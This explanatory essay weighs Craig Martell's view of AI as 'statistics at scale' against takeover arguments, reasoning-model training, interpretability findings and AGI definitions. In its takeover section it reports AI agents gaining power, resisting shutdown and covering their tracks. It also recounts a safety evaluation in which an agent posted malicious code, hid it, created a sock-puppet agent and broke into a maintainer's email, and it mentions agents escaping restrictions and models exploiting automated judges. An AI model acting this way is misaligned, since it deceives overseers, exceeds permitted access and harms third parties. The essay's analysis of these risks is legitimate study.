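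3. Power is useful for almost any goal. A system that people have switched off, or that has no money or computers, will achieve less of whatever it is aiming at. Hinton has therefore predicted that AI systems will develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* Christiano similarly wrote that training agents to get as much reward as possible might lead them to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks, as the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

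4. Competition will make it costly to wait until such systems are safe. In the interview published by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he said that if a company held back a very powerful system, there was a good chance that the system or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. The company's caution might then only let somebody else get ahead.

If all four premises are true, people may eventually be running systems that work against them and that they can't stop. The premises don't require the systems to be conscious or to hate anyone.

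A well-known military thought experiment illustrates the middle two premises. Col. Tucker Hamilton of the Air Force described a drone whose task was to destroy targets, but whose human operator sometimes told it not to. In the scenario, the drone killed the operator for interfering with its task. Stratton and Kehrt recount that social media filled with references to Skynet, and that the Air Force then explained it had never run such a test. Because the story was hypothetical, it is evidence only that the argument is easy to understand.

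By 2026, there was a real case that fit Christiano's argument. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. The human who maintained the software was an obstacle. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. It deceived people and gained access to complete its task, as the argument predicts. The case is still far from a takeover, which would require an agent to succeed against governments and armies.

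### Which premises Martell answered

Martell's advice to test each tool for each use works best when the tool does one thing. A tester can show a truck detector thousands of labeled photographs and count how many school buses it gets wrong. An agent that can write code, send messages and create other agents could do far more things than any tester can list. Tests also have to resemble real use, but nobody can safely give an agent a real opportunity to take over. Testers have to simulate one, and a system trained to score well has a strong incentive to behave well in the simulation. Justified confidence is therefore much harder to get in such an agent than in cruise control.

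His point that AI is not monolithic does little to rule out a takeover either. Christiano's definition uses the plural "systems", and a takeover could involve many copies of one model or several different models. Only some of them would need to be general and capable. Martell did question how capable the models of 2024 were when he said that they would not reason for people, but he gave no argument that later models would have the same limits.

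Martell barely addressed the premise about goals. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, came closer when she testified alongside him in September 2023. She said everyone wanted AI systems that did what people needed and nothing dangerous, but that nobody, including companies and researchers, really knew how to achieve that. Martell did say that models would always make some errors, but a model that mistakes a bus for a truck has failed at its task. The agent in the GitHub case was pursuing its task effectively, in a way that people would not have allowed.

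Making someone responsible for a system gives them a reason to be careful, which helps with ordinary accidents, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can switch the system off. In *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his written statement to the Oversight subcommittee, Martell also promised a "human fail-safe" and procedures for disengaging systems that behaved unexpectedly. These measures are more relevant to the worry about takeover, but they work only if the operators notice the problem and the system doesn't interfere with the switch. Even now, operators can fail to notice. Сизов reported that OpenAI was facing new scrutiny in September 2026 because its agents had broken out of their restrictions without its researchers knowing.

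Martell's views on competition were his most useful contribution to the debate about AI takeover, although he never presented them as an answer to it. If officials stopped believing that the first country to get AI would win everything, they would feel less pressure to deploy a system before it was ready. Yet Martell felt some of that pressure too, and told the March 2024 hearing that he agreed "100-percent" that the Pentagon had to go faster.

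### The dispute in November 2026

Christiano opened the first Hinton Lecture by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow development down. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

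These numbers are one expert's judgment and don't come from a model that others could check. They deserve some weight because his views had changed so much. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longtime believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He wanted the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared this view.

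The position closest to Martell's appeared the same week. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sorted views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. They thought many AI company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics held a view that often ignores the obstacles. Other people saw the obstacles clearly but wanted to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues took both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, even if AI designed drugs very quickly, clinical trials would still take years unless somebody reformed them.

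Like Martell, Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI depend heavily on the organizations that use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. But unlike him, they expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility of AI automating its own research.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Christiano partly about how close that is. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can easily check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Many of the mathematical results that impressed Christiano are the kind a computer can check, so both sides can be right about their own evidence. They still need to establish whether AI research is more like proving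 theorems or writing a good paper, and it probably includes a lot of both. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which should help to answer this.

They also disagree about what protects people. Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defense among many. They expect highly capable models to be widely available whatever any one lab does, so they want society to become better at withstanding the harm. Institutions' slowness to adopt AI is less reassuring in Christiano's scenario, because an agent that breaks into a computer does not have to wait for the computer's owner to adopt anything. It would still have to get past the computer's security, so stronger defenses could help even if alignment failed.

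## 2025 and 2026: "statistics at scale", reasoning models and the goal of AGI

### The interview of April 2025

A year after leaving the Pentagon, Martell gave the fullest account of his views in *What AI Really Is, And Isn't*, an Expert Insights podcast interview hosted by Joel Witts. By then developers were selling reasoning models. Martell said "reasoning model" was only a name that sounded good, like "artificial neural net", which he said had nothing to do with the brain. He called modern AI "just statistics at scale", saying that developers gather huge amounts of past data, build a model from it, and use the model to predict the future.

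Martell started out in philosophy and hoped to use AI to test ideas about human behavior. He learned instead that people are less special than they think, because simple statistical patterns solved most of AI's problems. But if statistics can do much of what people call intelligent, calling a machine "just" statistical does not show what it will be unable to do.

Asked whether machines would ever become sentient, Martell said that "sentience might just be statistics", but that he doubted it and couldn't imagine the current path leading to sentience. He also said he dislikes the word "hallucination" because it suggests a thinking being that has misread its own signals, when a statistical system has just made an error.

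Martell spoke about AGI near the end, when Witts asked what he hoped for and feared over the next five years. "I'm not a fan of even the goal of AGI," he said, then added, "That's fine if we get there, that's great." He wanted "a federation of small models", each built for a particular problem. Only a few companies can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to build the largest models, and he worried about an oligarchy. He also worried about the models' electricity use. He would rather a company offered ten things it did very well than one system meant to do everything. He gave no date for AGI and did not call it impossible, but he objected to making it a priority.

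### Later talks, and the interests of employers

After joining Lockheed Martin, Martell repeated the definition at a University of North Texas panel on 13 September 2025, saying "all AI is statistics at scale". *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*, published by the panel's moderator, Schick, records the discussion. Martell proposed dropping the term "artificial intelligence", which he called a fundraising buzzword from the 1950s. He said an AI system fails if its builders gather the wrong data, and he repeated his warning that models go out of date. For example, a program that has learned to tell roads from cattle paths may not recognize a road full of bomb craters.

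In January 2026, Martell told an aerospace forum in Orlando, "There is no thinking, there is no cognition, there is no magic," Aerospace America reported. He also said the Pentagon was right to push hard for AI. On 25 March, at a summit in Washington, he said he wanted people to focus on human-machine teaming because he did not believe statistics at scale would "get us to cognitive machines", according to Axios (2026). This is the closest he has come to forecasting the technology's limits, though he did not define "cognitive".

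His advice has suited his employers. Cohesity stores companies' backups and sells Gaia, a chatbot for searching them. Martell said in the interview that a company's own historical data was probably better for building its models than general internet data. At the Texas panel he said that startups are quick when a 70 or 80% solution will do, but that some weapons have to be 99.999% right from the start, such as a mortar fired between a hospital and a school. The example is a good one, but it also favors an old, careful contractor over its new rivals.

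Lockheed sells systems that keep a person in command. In August 2026 it promoted missile-defense software that recommends a weapon for each incoming threat and leaves the decision to commanders (Lockheed Martin, 2026). But the company itself uses general language models heavily. Jones reported in the *Hartford Business Journal* that more than 80,000 employees use its chatbot, Navigator, which includes about 20,000 AI agents.

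Martell already held most of these opinions at the Pentagon, so he did not get them from either of his later employers. The AI labs also have a financial interest, and a larger one, because a company that investors expect to build AGI can raise far more money than one that sells ten useful programs. Even so, Axios reported in the same newsletter that OpenAI was closing its video app and concentrating on coding and business users ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

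### Consciousness and capability

Martell took his argument about sentience from the philosopher John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Martell said that anyone who wants a conscious machine probably has to build an artificial brain, whereas developers are building simulated ones. A computer simulation of a heart, unlike an artificial heart, doesn't pump blood. Searle thought consciousness depended on what brains physically do, so a program that only imitated their workings would not have it.

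In Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Outsiders think a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule is not understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of person and rulebook might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, and philosophers still disagree about the argument.

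Searle's argument about understanding assumes that the room answers every question correctly, so it cannot show that a machine will lack that capability. Although a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated multiplication gives the actual product. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and the argument for AI takeover doesn't require consciousness either. If Martell meant "conscious" when he said "cognitive machines", he could be right and AGI could still arrive.

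### Deep learning and logistic regression

At the Texas panel, Martell said that deep learning is a variant of logistic regression with billions of variables. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the formula is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. If z is positive, p is above one half and the model outputs yes.

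Now suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one input is 1 and no otherwise. Computer scientists call this the exclusive-or problem, and logistic regression on these two inputs cannot solve it. When both inputs are 0, the answer must be no, so b must be negative. When only one is 1, the answer must be yes, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. But when both inputs are 1, the answer must be no, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative. Since b is also negative, adding it gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the previous inequality.

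Three logistic units in two layers can compute XOR. The first unit, with z = 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10, detects whether at least one input is 1. The second, with z = 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30, detects whether both are. The third takes their outputs, h₁ and h₂, as inputs and uses z = 20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10.

| x₁ | x₂ | At least one (h₁) | Both (h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
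| 0 | 1 | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0 | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 |

A statistician could make ordinary logistic regression work by adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input, but would have to know which input to add. A network with several layers can learn useful intermediate quantities by itself. Othello-GPT's internal board is a much richer example.

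Martell's comparison fits the final step of a language model well, since that step is a form of logistic regression in which each token is a possible outcome. The comparison leaves out the earlier layers, which compute the input to that step. Calling deep learning a variant of logistic regression is therefore a fair description of its parts, but it is very little help in judging what a large network can do.

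### Learning from attempts instead of old text

The claim that AI only models past data was a reasonable summary of the first stage of ChatGPT's training, but it fits reasoning models less well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from text, then used reinforcement learning, which means training on scored attempts.

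DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, on questions whose answers a program could check. The program compared the model's final answer to a math problem with the known one, and ran the model's code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its working and its answer in the right format. It gave the model no human examples of reasoning to copy and did not score the working itself.

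The model tried each question 16 times. The training program then gave each attempt a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, leaving format aside, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the network to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the network can change at once.

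DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in all. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

The model produced most of this training data itself, and it was rewarded for correct answers rather than for matching what somebody had written. One could reply that each attempt is in the past by the time the model learns from it. Martell's definition is true on that reading, but it also covers a person who learns chess by playing, and it no longer implies any limit.

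A better argument for Martell's view is that a model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve, and its early successes come from what it learned from human text. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Some researchers therefore suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this. On one older set of math problems, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when they were allowed enough attempts to use the same amount of computing. The reasoning models did better on newer competition problems, which could mean that they reason better or that the older problems had leaked into the training data.

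The method also needs answers that a program can check, which excludes a great deal of ordinary work. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge reasoning problems because models learn to exploit such judges.

### What researchers found inside a model

Experiments can help answer whether anything inside a language model resembles reasoning. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a network that was easier to interpret to imitate parts of the model. Many of its units, called features, responded to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or capital cities. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its answer changed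 as they expected from the tracing.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. The model produces one word at a time, but it can evidently plan further ahead. When it wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

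These findings are hard to reconcile with "no thinking" if thinking means planning or combining facts. They don't show that the model is conscious or that it reasons well in general. The researchers worked for the company that sells the model, and their tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that Martell could cite for caution. When the model added 36 and 59, one route estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In the April interview, Martell had praised chatbots that let users view their "thinking" because a user could see early when the reasoning was going wrong, but that helps only if the displayed steps are the ones that produced the answer.

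### The puzzles of *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models' reasoning by their performance on four puzzles, which the researchers could make harder by adding pieces. A simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

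The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to near zero, at around 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method did not help.

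Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after 4 moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had probably seen fewer of them in training. This is close to what Martell would predict.

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. But one of its points was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases. The team dropped them from a revised version of its paper and pointed out that the models had mostly failed at three pairs anyway.

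Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of room to write long lists of moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. It still struggled at around 8 disks, so output length was not the whole explanation. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, size was a poor guide to difficulty. The model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

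The remaining dispute is about tools. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they mostly wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues answered that a student who uses software in an integration exam hasn't shown any understanding of integration, and they cited the Chinese room. The researcher Lawrence Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT come with tools. Excluding tools, as the Apple team did, makes sense for measuring what a network can do unaided. Chan's question matters more for AGI, or for deciding whether a system is dangerous, because people will use the system with its tools.

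Later work supports both sides. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models without tools still failed on problems with many dependent steps, and that letting them run code largely fixed this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into tiny steps, had language models vote on each one, and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. A system that was 99.999% reliable on each move would have had about a 0.003% chance of doing that. So a system built from unreliable models can exceed Martell's five nines, at least on a task that splits into small steps with clear rules.

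### The results of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in a preprint called *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute bears on how much of the idea came from the agents, but no completed proof existed for them to copy. The claim of "no thinking" was wrong if it was meant to rule out results like this.

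The Remote Labor Index is a better test of ordinary work than mathematics. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A client would still have had reason to reject more than half of its work. But the rise took only thirteen months, and one general model did all the projects, which weakens Martell's case for building a separate small model for each problem.

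His warnings about errors have held up much better. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. In October, 14% of their answers were wrong or out of date, which is far short of five nines (99.999% accuracy). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude, though Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test. These questions are far easier than an open problem in mathematics, but voting rules change and differ from place to place, and nothing automatically checks the answer before a voter reads it.

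### Whether AGI is a clear enough goal

Martell complained that "the general" was not worth aiming at, and the goal has been vague. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to fix that in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The many co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who had disagreed in 2023 about how near AGI was.

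"A Definition of AGI" uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide ability into ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so they could not learn on the job as a new employee does. The definition makes progress measurable, but the equal weights are a choice, and a system that scored 90% could still be a poor employee if it could not store new memories.

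Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This is one person's judgment, and Legg works for a company trying to build AGI. A system could also meet his definition without meeting the stricter one in OpenAI's Charter. Martell has offered no estimate of his own.
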